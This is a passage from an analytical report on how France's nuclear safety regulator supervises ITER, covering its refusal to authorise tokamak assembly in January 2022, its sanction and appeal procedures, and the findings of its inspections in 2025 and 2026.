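### Refusing to authorise and ordering to stop

In February 2021, the ITER Organization asked ASN for permission to begin assembly. ASN refused in a letter of January 2022, *Iter INB no 174* (2022). In law, a refusal is very different from an order to stop, although people often describe this one as France halting ITER.

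A refusal stops the operator from passing the hold point but does not withdraw any permission it already has. The ITER Organization had broken no rule, and it could continue any work that the hold point did not cover. Perrier wrote a month later that the letter had not yet affected the assembly schedule, because workers were still preparing the next components outside the pit. ASN did not have to prove a danger or a breach, because the operator has to show that the next step is safe. The requirement does not mention a minister or set a date by which a refusal lapses.

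The regulator has to justify an order to stop, because it interrupts work that the operator is otherwise entitled to do. The Environment Code allows such orders on two grounds, breach of the rules and danger.

If the operator commits a breach, the authority first issues a formal notice (*mise en demeure*) under Articles L. 596-4 and L. 171-8, telling it to comply by a deadline. This no longer always requires a vote of the commissioners, who delegated the power to ASNR's director-general, with some reservations, in *Décision n° 2026-DC-032* (2026). If the operator ignores the notice, Article L. 171-8 allows the authority to make it deposit the cost of the necessary work, have the work done at the operator's expense, obtain a fine, or suspend the installation or the work in progress until the operator complies. Before taking any of these measures, the authority must give its grounds and allow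 the operator to respond, according to the text of the article in the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2021-953 QPC* (2021).

A separate sanctions committee imposes the fines. It can act only if the commissioners establish that the operator has not complied with a formal notice and then refer the case to it. The maximum fine for a basic nuclear installation is 10 million euros, according to ASN's *Nuclear safety and radiation protection*. Under ASN's rules of procedure, the committee has up to three years from the finding of the breach to act. Article L. 596-8 allows the authority to negotiate a settlement instead, which the committee must approve. Fines would be a weak threat against ITER even without the organisation's immunity from execution, because the maximum is less than 2% of what the members expect to set aside for dismantling alone.

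*Le décret scélérat* (Laponche, 2026), a critical note on French nuclear policy, reprints Article R. 596-6, which requires the minister for nuclear safety to approve some of the regulator's sanction decisions before they reach the operator. If the regulator declares the matter urgent, its decision takes effect at once without this approval. But it must immediately send the minister the decision and its reasons, and the minister can end the measure by publishing a reasoned order in the official gazette. The regulator is therefore less independent when it punishes than when it declines to authorise. A French government that wanted to protect ITER from an urgent sanction could legally do so, but it would have to give its reasons publicly.

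The route for danger needs no breach. The Conseil d'État's *N° 351986* (2013), a judgment on the Fessenheim nuclear power station in Alsace, quotes the two main provisions:

- Under Article L. 593-21, the minister may suspend an installation that presents serious risks for as long as it takes to remove them. Except in an emergency, the minister must first hear the operator and ask for the regulator's opinion.
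- Under Article L. 593-22, the regulator itself suspends an installation, provisionally, if the risks are both serious and imminent, and informs the minister without delay. At the time of the judgment such a suspension could last three months at most.

The government also holds the most drastic power, which is to order the final shutdown of an installation. Under the *Loi n° 2006-686 du 13 juin 2006* (2006), it can do this by decree, after consulting the regulator and receiving an opinion from the Conseil d'État, which acts here as its legal adviser.

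These powers are hard to apply to ITER today. Both articles on danger provide for suspending an installation's *operation*, and ITER is not operating. It has no tritium on site and its structure is not yet radioactive, so a serious and imminent risk to the public would be hard to show. During construction, the regulator's useful power is to withhold the next approval. Once tritium arrives, that power will gradually weaken as the remaining hold points are passed, and the suspension powers will become easier to use because there will be a dangerous activity to suspend.

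The regulator has refused ITER permission, but there is no public sign that it has gone further and issued a formal notice, a fine or a suspension. A formal notice would be hard to keep quiet because the regulator must send it to the prefect and the local information commission. In the preface to the ITER Organization's 2025 safety report, the Director-General reports five inspections and a constructive dialogue with ASNR, and mentions no sanction. A preface by the operator is weak evidence on its own, but it is consistent with the rest of the record, in which ASN got the further analysis it wanted without imposing a sanction. If the ITER Organization had started welding without permission, the refusal would have become the first step in the procedure for breaches.

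### Appealing to the Conseil d'État

An operator that disagrees with the regulator's decision can challenge it before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Article R. 596-8 gives the operator two months from the day it receives the decision. ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026), which removed the vacuum vessel from the rules on pressure equipment, states in its fifth article that the ITER Organization may appeal to this court. The organisation's immunity does not prevent it from suing.

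In disputes over nuclear licence conditions, a French administrative court can replace the authority's decision with its own, a power known as full jurisdiction (*pleine juridiction*). In an ordinary challenge to an official decision, it can only annul the decision or leave it in place. The court could therefore delete or rewrite one of ITER's binding requirements, and in principle it could grant an agreement that ASNR had refused. The power to grant an agreement is important for ITER because annulling a refusal would still leave the organisation without the permission it needs. An appeal does not in itself suspend the contested decision, so work that ASNR had refused to allow would normally have to wait for the judgment.

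How far the judges would go on a technical question is less certain. In the Fessenheim case, an association based in Basel, several individuals and a grain company from the German side of the Rhine asked ASN and the ministers to shut the power station down at once. They received no answer, which counts as a refusal, so they went to court. The judges questioned the parties at a special hearing in April 2013 and examined the earthquake and flood risks in detail. They noted that checks had shown the plant would function normally in an earthquake releasing five times the energy of the one that struck Basel in 1356. They rejected the applicants' arguments on both risks, relying largely on assessments by ASN and the operator.

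That is one case, and the applicants wanted the regulator to be stricter. An operator asking for leniency would at least have its own engineers and safety file, but it would need the court to find that a weld or a concrete slab was safe after the specialised authority had said that nobody had shown it to be. Judges seem unlikely to do that unless the regulator had made a plain error. Doing more analysis is usually a quicker way to get approval, and the ITER Organization's specialists began that work in 2022.

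Third parties have much longer to appeal. Article R. 596-8 gives them two years from publication, and for many of the regulator's decisions the period runs until two years after the installation is commissioned. On ITER's current schedule, neighbours might still be able to challenge some of its conditions in 2037. The Ministère de l'économie's *Décret portant diverses dispositions d'accélération et de simplification des procédures* (2026), a draft put out for public consultation in June, would cut both periods to six months from January 2027 and leave the operator's two months unchanged. It would also send disputes over related permits, such as building permits, straight to the Conseil d'État. The draft's stated aim is to help small modular reactors, but as Laponche points out, it covers every basic nuclear installation, including ITER. He argues that it would make lawsuits by environmental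 groups harder and more expensive.

Neither version of the rule is much help to ITER's members. Third parties may appeal because of the dangers an installation poses to health or the environment. A grain trader across the Rhine can meet that condition, but Japan or India, whose complaint would be about cost and delay, probably could not. The members would need the ITER Organization to sue on their behalf. If they asked the Council to decide on such a lawsuit, Euratom could arguably block it with its special vote on Article 14 matters.

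## What inspectors examine and how far their reach extends

Between licensing decisions, the regulator follows ITER through inspections. Inspectors visit the site, look at components, read records and question engineers, then ask the ITER Organization to explain or correct what they have found. ASNR's *Le contrôle des installations nucléaires* (2025), a set of slides on its methods, presents inspections and authorisations as separate tools. Whatever the findings, an inspection does not give ITER the agreement it needs to start a new stage, nor does it in itself stop work already under way.

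Different offices of the regulator handle licensing and inspection. ASN (2022) sent its refusal on assembly from its headquarters at Montrouge, outside Paris, while its Marseille division sends the inspection letters to ITER.

### From the visit to the reply

On 3 December 2025, inspectors visited the assembly hall, the reactor pit, where three sector modules then stood, and the space between the two foundation slabs under the tokamak buildings. They also read a sample of ITER's non-conformity reports, which document departures from specifications. French rules require the operator to record each departure, find its cause and deal with it.

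Twenty days later, the deputy head of the Marseille division wrote to the Director-General. These letters have a fixed layout: a summary, demands that ITER must treat as a priority, other demands, and observations that need no answer. ASNR (2025) made seven demands in this letter, none of them a priority.

Four of the seven concerned a contractor that ITER suspected of fraud in making supports that count as important for safety. ITER had told ASNR of its suspicion on 24 November, and early results of its investigation seemed to confirm it. The supports were supposed to have a paint that workers can clean of radioactive contamination, but the contractor had not met this requirement. The work concerned had already stopped by the time of the visit. ASNR asked what the paint was for, how ITER had supervised the manufacture, whether the contractor's other work had the same problem, and what ITER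 would change in its controls.

Two demands dealt with defects that take years to resolve. The tokamak buildings rest on seismic bearings, pads that reduce how much the buildings would shake in an earthquake. A 2018 non-conformity report records that some outer bearings had separated from the slab above them. ITER measures the separation every three months, and the readings show it gradually closing as construction proceeds. The inspectors noticed that the reading for summer 2025 was missing. ASNR asked ITER to decide whether the missing reading was itself a breach of the rules, and to explain how it tracks long-running repairs in general.

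The last demand was about the temporary column in the middle of the pit, which helps to hold the sector modules in position. When workers lowered the second module in 2025, the column and the modules moved, which ITER had not expected. ITER added bracing before lowering the third, which kept the movement within acceptable limits. After the third module was in place, ASNR wanted ITER to account for how the earlier movement had affected the column's anchorage in the slab.

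ITER had two months to reply and had to set a deadline for each commitment it made. ASNR reminded the Director-General that the organisation must address every finding, including those that had not led to a formal demand. ASNR publishes its letters on its website. The ITER Organization answers each one in writing, but the undertaking to publish does not cover its answers, so outsiders who can usually read the letters may not see the replies.

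### The inspections of 2025

ASNR inspected ITER five times in 2025, each time at the ITER site. The Headquarters Agreement originally set a minimum of five inspections a year.

| Visit | Theme | Matters examined | Demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Supervision of contractors | A change of contractor, welding records, cooling and vacuum equipment | 6 |
| 15 May | General inspection | Effects of a design change, a weld repair, tritium storage | 8 |
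| 7 August | Design and construction | ITER's internal safety checks, a new heating building, the positioning of sector 5 | 8 |
| 29 October (unannounced) | Supervision of contractors | New supervision arrangements, faulty pipes | 5 |
| 3 December | Design and construction | Suspected fraud, seismic bearings, movement in the pit | 7 |

None of the 34 demands was a priority. ITER also receives few visits by French standards. ASNR reports that in 2024 its inspectors visited the Tricastin nuclear power station in the Rhône valley 36 times and the uranium plants beside it 56 times. Those sites handle radioactive material every day, while ITER does not yet have any tritium.

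In its report on 2025, ASNR made three general criticisms of ITER: the project had not finished reorganising its safety work, its records did not always let a reader trace what had been done, and it was not taking adequate account of the many design changes under way.

The reorganisation began in October 2024 and gave the engineering and construction teams more responsibility for safety, leaving a small group to check on them. According to ASNR's letter of 14 August 2025, ITER has two internal safety inspectors, who carry out about fifteen inspections a year between them. Activity on the site and at suppliers had grown sharply, and ASNR was not convinced that this was enough. ASNR's own inspectors made an unannounced visit in October 2025. Its letter of 13 November 2025 records that ITER was still introducing its new system for supervising contractors and had not finished the document describing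 it.

In March, inspectors found poor traceability in the records for pipes in the vacuum vessel's pressure relief system, where some signature dates were missing and others were incorrect. They also examined a case from January in which someone had set a welding machine to 200 amperes when the maximum was 143. The consortium responsible had been short of welding engineers, and ASNR asked ITER in its letter of 12 March 2025 to consider staffing as a possible cause. In May, inspectors found a weld that a contractor had repaired without following the prescribed method or the limit on the number of repairs. In October, they looked into a delivery of pipes in which ITER had found rust and badly finished welds by passing a camera through them.

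Many of these are paperwork faults, and none had any radiological effect. But records matter more at ITER than on most building sites, because once the machine is radioactive, nobody will be able to climb in to inspect a doubtful weld, and the manufacturing file may be the best evidence of how that weld was made.

The August visit also covered a non-conformity in the positioning of sector 5. ASNR asked for the updated report once ITER had analysed the causes and chosen its corrective measures, but did not say how large the error was. ITER installed the sector in the pit in November.

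The complaint about design changes is the most substantial of the three. ITER has decided to line the vacuum vessel with tungsten instead of beryllium, which requires an additional system that uses boron to trap oxygen inside the vessel. In its letter of 21 May 2025, ASNR asked what new accidents this system could cause. The regulator also raised a problem with an upcoming test of a device that removes hydrogen from the pressure-relief system. The test requirements provided for beryllium or tungsten dust, but the vessel might now contain boron dust as well. Unless ITER revised the test programme, it could qualify the device for conditions that no longer matched the reactor.

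Inspections in 2026 found similar weaknesses and nothing that led ASNR to make a priority demand. The visits in February, April and July were unannounced. In February, inspectors followed up a second suspected fraud, an apparently counterfeit lifting plan, and found that a manufacturer had made cooling-system supports from a seemingly outdated drawing (ASNR, 2026). In its letter of 28 April 2026, ASNR noted that the same person was listed as the operator of a valve test in one document and as its checker in another. By July, ASNR (2026) considered the follow-up of the work it had examined broadly satisfactory, but still wanted clearer non-conformity reports.

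### French rules in foreign factories

Most of the reactor arrives as finished components, so inspectors who stayed on the site would see many mistakes only after delivery. French law addresses this through an order of 7 February 2012, which sets general rules for basic nuclear installations and makes the operator responsible for supervising its outside contractors. These include the members' domestic agencies and their subcontractors, as ASN (2020) pointed out after a visit to South Korea. French law therefore requires ITER to supervise the agencies of the same members that own it and sit on its Council.

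The rules apply to a factory through contracts. ITER identifies the equipment that matters for safety and defines the requirements it must meet. The domestic agency passes these to its manufacturer, which writes a plan listing each step of the work and its checks. ITER and the agency can add their own hold points to the plan. Requirement 174-53 of ITER's licence also obliges ITER to take account of the project's international character when it supervises the agencies and their suppliers.

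In 2025 the ITER Organization audited all seven domestic agencies. Its auditors travelled to China, the United States, Japan and South Korea, and audited the Russian, European and Indian agencies remotely. The Russian audit, in July, covered parts including the upper ports of the vacuum vessel and equipment for the superconducting magnets. That month, ITER's internal safety inspectors also remotely examined the Russian agency and NIIEFA, a Russian institute working on the project. ITER gives no reason for working remotely, and it also audited the European and Indian agencies that way, so the war in Ukraine may not be the reason. Remote auditors can read the files but depend on the supplier to show them the workshop.

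French inspectors have visited foreign factories themselves, first on 19 December 2013 at Monfalcone in Italy, where a consortium was preparing to make Europe's vacuum vessel sectors (ASN, *ITER*, 2014). The supply chain already had at least four tiers: the European agency, the consortium, its suppliers, and their suppliers. ASN (2014) found that ITER's chart of the chain listed no companies at the fourth tier, although some existed, and that ITER could not rule out a fifth tier. Five steel plates had left Sweden for Monfalcone before anyone had cleared the hold points on preparing them for shipment. ITER had also struggled to get suppliers' documents that it needed as the nuclear operator, and had shared its safety policy with contractors only by posting it on its website. ASN told it to secure access to the documents and to make sure that every contractor knew the policy. All seven ITER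 members signed the latest version of the policy in November 2025.

The other visits were to the Hyundai Heavy Industries works at Ulsan in South Korea. In January 2014, the regulator's pressure-equipment specialists inspected the work there of AIB Vinçotte, a Belgian company that was assessing whether the vacuum vessel conformed to the rules (ASN, 2014). In April 2015, inspectors found the arrangements for the Korean sectors broadly satisfactory, but noted that ITER had no procedure for learning what manufacturers' internal audits revealed about safety (ASN, 2015). Inspectors returned in December 2019, when sector 6 was nearly complete. Nuclear Engineering International reported in 2020 that two permanent inspectors at the factory represented ASN. They more likely worked for an outside inspection body, since ASN mentioned only the 2015 inspection when it described its earlier presence at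 the site.

France has no authority of its own over a Korean or Italian factory. In its letters after the 2013, 2015 and 2019 visits, ASN cited the Headquarters Agreement, treated ITER as the inspected party and made demands only of the Director-General. After the January 2014 visit, ASN wrote instead to AIB Vinçotte, the company it had gone to Ulsan to inspect. The inspectors presumably entered with the manufacturer's consent, and ASN had announced at least the 2013 and 2015 visits in advance. A manufacturer has good reason to agree, because ITER can hardly use a component it cannot justify to the French regulator.

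These visits can miss important defects. In December 2019, ASN examined a sample of the welds, X-ray films and records for sector 6 and found no fault in the manufacturing. In April 2020, after checks at 45,000 inspection points, Hyundai and the Korean agency declared that the sector met every specification, but it later turned out to have dimensional defects. A foreign regulator on a two-day visit was unlikely to find defects that the manufacturer, the agency and ITER had all missed or underestimated.

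### What the regulator learns

Each member knows a great deal about the components its own agency buys, but the regulator can examine components from all the members. In March 2025, after learning that work on structures for the vacuum vessel's ports was moving to a new contractor in China, ASNR asked for a list of ITER's main safety-related contracts. For each contract, the list was to name the contractor, show whether ITER or a domestic agency had placed it, and mark significant changes. The regulator can also ask for the files behind a decision, as it did in a dispute in 2021.

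On 2 July of that year, inspectors asked for a set of project change requests, the internal files in which ITER records a proposed modification, comments on it, its likely effects and how the decision was reached. ITER produced some during the visit and, after reminders, sent extracts from the rest. The inspectors received the complete files only on 20 July. ASN (2021) replied that its inspectors were entitled to originals or exact copies, quoting the Environment Code and Article 14 of the ITER Agreement, and treated the difficulty in obtaining the files as a breach of the rules. A member's delegate can question the Director-General in the Council, but French inspectors can arrive without warning and choose which files to read.

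The regulator supervises the whole French nuclear industry, so it may also hear of a dishonest supplier before ITER does. In 2021, ITER discovered falsified welders' certificates after an alert from ASN. That same year, a manufacturer admitted that someone had altered test reports, and ASN told nuclear operators to check whether they had bought from the supplier involved. ITER had used metal from that group, though not from the plant in question.

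Much of what inspectors learn, however, comes from ITER. The organisation itself reported both the fraud over the supports and the suspect lifting plan, and inspectors generally work from non-conformities that ITER or its contractors have already written up. Five visits a year may well miss a defect that nobody on the project has noticed. Members can also read the published letters, so they may lack mainly the details the regulator has in the full reports, the analyses of causes and ITER's replies. Those details concern safety, and the regulator is independent. There is no public evidence that French ministers or companies have used them to gain an advantage over the other members.

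It can, however, influence a licensing decision. In October 2021, inspectors made an unannounced visit and asked about dimensional errors in sectors 1 and 6, which might affect the welding methods described in ITER's application to begin assembly. ASN passed the documents they obtained to IRSN, the technical institute reviewing the application, and gave ITER a month to analyse the consequences.

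## The hold point on tokamak assembly and the refusal of January 2022

ASN puts a hold point before a step that is hard to undo. Correcting a mistake under a metre and a half of concrete, or inside a steel ring that neutrons have made radioactive, may take years or be impossible. The regulator therefore asks for the evidence while the operator can still change its plans. Refusing later would be much harder, because it would mean telling the operator to tear out finished work.

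### How requirement 174-07 took shape

ASN's *Décision n°2013-DC-0379* (2013) created the hold point on assembling the reactor in a single sentence, followed by a list of studies that ITER had to submit first. These covered, among other things, the risk of a hydrogen or dust explosion if air or water entered the vacuum vessel, the ability of ultrasonic testing to find flaws, and how high the groundwater could rise without endangering the installation. The list also included a much broader item, a summary justifying the design of everything important to safety.

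The 2013 text did not define when assembly begins. In October 2015 ASN restricted the requirement to equipment inside the cryostat, the outer vacuum casing that will surround the vessel and the magnets. It specified that assembly begins when ITER places the first piece of tokamak equipment inside the cryostat. That equipment includes coils, cooling systems and fuel pipes as well as the vessel. ITER also had to submit its file at least a year before it planned to start assembly.

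### The slab and its load

The tokamak and the buildings around it stand on a reinforced concrete slab 120 metres long, 80 metres wide and more than 1.5 metres thick. On 10 July 2014, ASN allowed ITER to pour the part under the tokamak. In the covering letter, *Notification de l’autorisation de coulage du béton de la zone du radier* (2014), ASN's director-general, Jean-Christophe Niel, accepted that the support was strong enough but was unhappy with how ITER had calculated this.

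ITER's engineers had added their safety margins to the steel reinforcement at the end of the calculation, instead of to the loads at the beginning. The slab was robust, but the calculation did not show how much extra weight or force the slab could take. ASN wanted to know this before assembly because nobody had experience, at this scale, of some of the forces involved, such as the jolt when a plasma suddenly collapses. The rules for nuclear installations might also change, and so might the experimental programme, which ITER had planned only in outline for its twenty years of operation. Niel therefore asked for a self-contained file on the tokamak's support, showing the remaining margins, at least six months before assembly.

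He also complained that ITER had submitted an essential piece of modelling during the review, and told it not to do so again. He added that ITER's contractors kept making errors in design studies because they had not properly accounted for the safety requirements.

The request for a load file appears only in this letter. ASN's *Décision no 2014-DRC-028511* (2014), the formal decision that accompanied the letter, approved the pour without mentioning assembly. By January 2022, ASN was treating the request as a condition for passing the next hold point. The request had also become more demanding. In 2014 ASN had asked for the margins, and now it wanted ITER to check the loads against its finalised design.

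### Two applications and a letter

ITER first asked in March 2020 to begin assembly. ASN found the file inconsistent and insufficiently justified in places, and sent many requests for more information. ITER applied again on 1 February 2021, which gave ASN a year to examine the file.

The answer came a week before the deadline. In ASN's *Demande d’engagement de l’assemblage des équipements du tokamak à l’intérieur du cryostat* (2022), a three-page letter dated 25 January 2022, the authority's chairman, Bernard Doroszczuk, gave seven reasons for refusing:

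1. ITER was planning to expose the installation to more neutrons than the design allowed for. The licence expresses the limit as a fluence, the total quantity of neutrons that passes through a given area, and sets it at 0.3 megawatt-years per square metre. A surface receiving 0.3 megawatts of neutron energy per square metre would reach that limit in a year, after about 4 × 10²⁴ fusion neutrons had passed through each square metre.
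2. ITER's radiation maps, which predict the radiation levels in and around the buildings, did not show that it could keep exposure under control. They did not properly account for the gradual activation of the materials. ASN also wanted realistic but cautious estimates for people working in rooms next to the nuclear buildings.
3. ITER had not finished designing the shielding that is to protect workers and the public. The shielding is heavy enough to affect the tokamak's support.
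4. ITER had itself reported large uncertainties about how much radioactive material an accident could release. The answer might change the ventilation and detritiation systems, and with them the weight of the installation. Doroszczuk called the material "fission products", an odd term for a fusion reactor. He probably meant activated dust and similar material.
5. The computer model of the building's structure was out of date. It left out changes in weight from recent and forthcoming design modifications, as well as known defects such as the gaps between the slab and some of its seismic bearings.
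6. The same model omitted some extreme cases, including the very severe earthquake that French nuclear operators have had to consider since Fukushima. It also omitted some combinations of loads, such as heat together with the pressure from a complete release of the helium that cools the magnets.
7. Because of the dimensional errors in sectors 1 and 6, the first two on the site, ITER could not be sure that its planned methods for welding them and checking the welds would work.

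Few of these points appear by name in requirement 174-07, although the broad item on justifying the design could cover most of them. Doroszczuk relied on the 2014 letter instead. He concluded that ITER had not met the condition on loads, so assembly could not begin.

### More shielding, more weight

Several of the seven problems are linked. More neutrons mean more activation, so the people around the machine need more shielding. Shielding is heavy, and the slab has to carry it. By 2022 the slab had long been in place, so ITER could not simply make it thicker.

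Extra weight also changes how the building behaves in an earthquake. The licence conditions set by ASN require the seismic bearings to withstand a compressive stress of 8 megapascals under normal load and to give the building a natural frequency of 0.6 hertz, meaning that it would sway back and forth about once every 1.7 seconds. For a mass m resting on bearings of stiffness k, the frequency is

f = (1/2π) √(k/m)

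If the mass rose by a tenth and the stiffness stayed the same, the frequency would fall to about 0.57 hertz and the stress on the bearings would rise by a tenth. That would not necessarily be dangerous, but engineers would have to recheck how every piece of safety equipment in the building responds to shaking.

Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn’t clear* (2022) gives the foundation's capacity as 140,000 tons. That figure must include the buildings, because the finished vacuum vessel will weigh only a small fraction of that. The magazine also reported that ASN considered the planned two-metre concrete shield inadequate. The letter is more cautious, stating that the shielding was unfinished and that ITER had not yet shown that people would be safe behind it.

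ITER could resolve the conflict by producing fewer neutrons, placing the shielding more efficiently, or proving that the slab had capacity to spare. Doroszczuk recommended a thorough design review, preferably with outside contributors, before ITER applied again. If the review showed that ITER could not limit workers' exposure without overloading the structure, it was to propose a remedy and explain how that would affect the reactor's future operation. ASN left the engineering decisions to ITER, but one possible outcome was a more modest research programme than the seven members had agreed to pay for.

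### ITER's account of the letter

The ITER Organization explained the decision to the public five weeks later, on 28 February. Perrier (2022), in *The next step in ITER licensing*, described hold points as a customary part of nuclear regulation and requests for information as normal for the first machine of its kind. His description and ASN's differ considerably:

| Subject | ASN's letter, 25 January | ITER's article, 28 February |
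|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Assembly cannot begin | ASN could not release the hold point and wanted "some further clarifications" |
| What ITER must provide | A design review, then a new file with the finalised design and complete demonstrations | Additional modelling, explanation and analysis |
| Neutron budget | Above the design limit | Not mentioned |
| Radiation maps | Do not show that exposure is under control | Need "complementary explanation" |
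| Material released in an accident | Large uncertainties | Not mentioned |
| Vessel sectors | Welding and inspection methods may not be suitable | "Limited" deviations that require adjustments to the robotic welding |
| Timing | No new date | No effect on the assembly schedule "to date" |

Perrier was right about the schedule, because ITER could not weld anything until it had two modules in the pit, and the second was months from ready. But "clarifications" poorly describes a request for a new application based on a finished design, and it would have led readers of the article to expect ITER to settle the matter by answering some questions.

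ITER may have had doubts about its timetable. World Nuclear News' *ITER tokamak assembly put on hold by regulator* quotes it as aiming to give ASN "all answers" by the end of April. The article on ITER's website has the same sentence, but with "key answers" and the second quarter instead. ITER apparently softened the wording after publication.

Some press reports exaggerated in the other direction. World Nuclear News wrote that ASN had ordered ITER to postpone assembly, and Physics Today wrote that ASN had ordered a halt, but ASN had only refused permission for the next step.

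### What ITER could still do

The ITER Organization understood the hold point to mean that it could not weld the first two sectors together. It had already linked the hold point to the start of welding in its annual report for 2020, before the refusal, and it did so again in its report for 2021.

The text of the requirement is much stricter. Since 2015, it has defined the start of assembly as the moment ITER places the first piece of tokamak equipment inside the cryostat, and coils count as tokamak equipment. According to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2021* (2024), workers placed two ring-shaped magnets, 10 and 17 metres in diameter, in the pit in April and September 2021, and the first of 18 smaller correction coils in October. On a literal reading of the requirement, ITER therefore began assembly in April 2021, nine months before ASN refused permission to start.

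ASN does not seem to have objected. The smaller of the two ring magnets was to rest on temporary supports until the vessel was complete, so ITER could still move it. Doroszczuk applied the same test of reversibility in the letter, where he urged ITER not to do anything "difficult to reverse" (*difficilement réversible*) to the misshapen sectors in case they needed repairs. ASN was evidently enforcing the purpose of the hold point more than its exact words. This helped ITER but left it dependent on ASN's tolerance. If ASN had insisted on the definition it wrote in 2015, ITER would have had a weak case for continuing to place parts in the pit.

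On 11 May 2022, less than four months after the refusal, ITER lowered its first sector module into the pit, containing sector 6, one of the two misshapen sectors. This proved hard to reverse when ITER had to take the module out again in July 2023. World Nuclear News' *ITER component removed for repairs* describes an operation that took almost four days and more than a hundred steps, with extra guiding systems, because the specifications for the assembly tools did not cover lifting a module back out. A weld between two sectors would have been far harder to undo.

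Elsewhere on the site, work continued much as before. Teams installed cooling pipes, cryogenic lines and electrical equipment, and builders added floors to the tritium building. About 4,900 people worked at ITER during 2022, slightly more than in 2021, according to the ITER Organization's *Rapport d’information 2022* (2024).

### The defects that stopped assembly

In November 2022, ITER announced that it was suspending assembly of the vessel after finding serious defects in two kinds of component. The ITER Organization's *Key components to be repaired* describes the defects.

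Some of the defects were in the thermal shields, the silver-coated panels between the vacuum vessel and the magnets. In November 2021, helium tests revealed leaks in a panel delivered a year and a half earlier. The panels had been cleaned with hydrochloric acid before plating, and traces of chlorine remained in tiny pockets beside the welds that attach the cooling pipes. The chlorine, combined with stress from bending and welding the pipes, slowly cracked the metal. The deepest cracks reached 2.2 millimetres, enough to go through the pipe wall.

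There are about 23 kilometres of this piping. Pietro Barabaschi, who had become Director-General that autumn, decided ITER had to assume the problem was widespread, because a leak during operation would be too serious. In a completed module, the shield lies in a narrow gap between the vessel and the coils, so repairing it in the pit would be extremely difficult. ITER therefore had to lift out the module it had installed in May and take it apart.

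The other defects were in the vessel sectors. Manufacturers make each sector by welding four segments together, and the welding had distorted the outer shells beyond the permitted tolerance. The edges where neighbouring sectors meet were therefore no longer the right shape for the automated welding tools. All three sectors that ITER had received by then had this fault. Physics Today had attributed the misalignment of the first two to damage on the voyage from South Korea. Welding is the more likely cause, because the three sectors travelled separately but had the same kind of defect.

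In February, ITER expected to deal with the sectors by adjusting the welding robots. It later planned to repair the installed sector in the pit. By November, because the module had to come out anyway, it had decided to repair all three sectors outside the pit by adding metal to their edges. An approved inspection body acting for ASN was taking part in the technical discussions. ASN's doubts about the sectors were therefore justified. But Doroszczuk's letter does not mention the thermal shields, which were the reason ITER had to remove the module.

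### How much delay did the regulator cause?

The project was already late when the letter arrived. ITER's 2025 target for first plasma made no allowance for delays, as a spokesman acknowledged in World Nuclear News' *ITER fusion project preparing to outline revised timetable*. On the day Perrier's article appeared, Massimo Garribba of the European Commission told a European Parliament committee that construction would finish at least 17 months late. According to Physics Today, that estimate excluded any delay from ASN's decision. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's head of engineering, told the magazine that the pandemic alone had caused about 20 months of delay.

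Bécoulet expected ASN to lift the hold point by early autumn 2022, so that assembly could resume in November, a couple of months behind schedule. In November, ITER itself suspended assembly. The refusal therefore delayed welding by at most about two months before the defects would have stopped it anyway. The delay was probably shorter, because problems with the thermal shields were already disrupting preparation of the modules in the second half of the year, and ITER could not weld until it had two modules in the pit.

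After November 2022, the defective components and the lack of ASN's agreement were each enough to prevent ITER from welding. When the ITER Council met that month, the organisation was still working on its answers to ASN, though Perrier had hoped to provide the main ones months earlier. In its report on 2022, ASN was still asking for a new file with the finalised design. Bécoulet's forecast had been too optimistic. Even without defective parts, the project would have been waiting for permission at the end of the year, and probably for much longer.

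The regulator caused almost no delay in 2022 because ITER stopped assembly before the refusal could have much effect. If ITER's components had been sound, the refusal would have held up the vessel until ITER completed its design and convinced ASN. The short delay is therefore weak evidence about how much power the regulator has.

ASN's refusal probably did not save time, because ITER was not close to welding two modules together in January 2022. If it had welded them quickly, workers might later have had to cut them apart to reach the cracked pipes. But ITER had known about the first leak since November 2021 and would probably have understood the problem before a second module was ready.

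In its annual report for 2022, the ITER Organization attributed the delays since 2016 to supply problems during the pandemic, slow manufacturing of components that nobody had made before, and difficulties assembling them. It did not list the regulator as a cause, but ASNR could still affect the schedule later. In its *Décision 2026-DC-042* (2026), ASNR was still expecting answers under requirement 174-07. Its agreement could determine when welding begins once all nine modules are in the pit.

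### Was the refusal reasonable?

In ITER's defence, Bécoulet told Physics Today that ASN was used to fission reactors, which it sees one after another and can judge quickly, whereas with ITER both sides were still learning. He also thought ITER had created some of the difficulty by being too scrupulous. ASN had wanted "envelopes and margins", meaning upper limits that would hold whatever the final details were. ITER instead supplied a highly detailed three-dimensional model, and ASN then followed the details, which kept changing as designers completed their work.

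This is partly right. If ITER had given ASN a safe upper limit for the weight of the shielding, a later change to one wall would not have invalidated the analysis. But the mistake Bécoulet describes is mostly ITER's, and ASN had asked for the margins on the slab in 2014. Better presentation also would not have fixed a neutron budget above the design limit or misshapen sectors.

A more serious objection is that ASN asked for too much too early. ITER is an experiment, and its designers are still working on some parts while others are already on the site. If the regulator requires a final design for all the equipment associated with the vessel before anyone may weld two sectors together, a late change to one system can delay the whole machine. The members pay for that delay but have no say in the regulator's decision.

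ASN's defenders can point out that ITER could not later replace the slab under a finished reactor or send people into a radioactive vessel to add protection. ASN also needed to know the weight and radiation of equipment that was still being designed. Europe pays the largest share of the cost, so a French regulator trying to benefit the host at the other members' expense would be unlikely to choose delay.

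The project's leaders later accepted much of the criticism of how ITER worked. ASN found that ITER's handling of the sector defects and some other manufacturing problems in 2022 showed a lack of safety culture, and stressed that the regulator needed prompt and complete information. In his preface to the ITER Organization's safety report for that year, Barabaschi wrote that the organisation sometimes had to question its procedures and culture, especially on quality and safety. The Council welcomed his commitment to be open with ASN. It also called for a quality culture across the whole project, according to World Nuclear News' *Defects found in two key components of ITER's tokamak* (2022).

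The seven objections may not all have been necessary. The case for refusing was strongest on the sectors, which ITER soon found needed major repairs, and on the loads, where a mistake would be almost impossible to correct. It was weaker on the demand for a finalised design. Bécoulet said that ASN wanted upper limits, but Doroszczuk's letter shows that ASN requested the finished design. If ITER could have set reliable limits on the weight and radiation of the equipment it was still designing, ASN could have allowed the welding before the last drawings were ready. But in January 2022 ITER had not provided such limits, and its planned neutron exposure already exceeded the limit in its licence.

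## How the project and the regulator adapted after 2022

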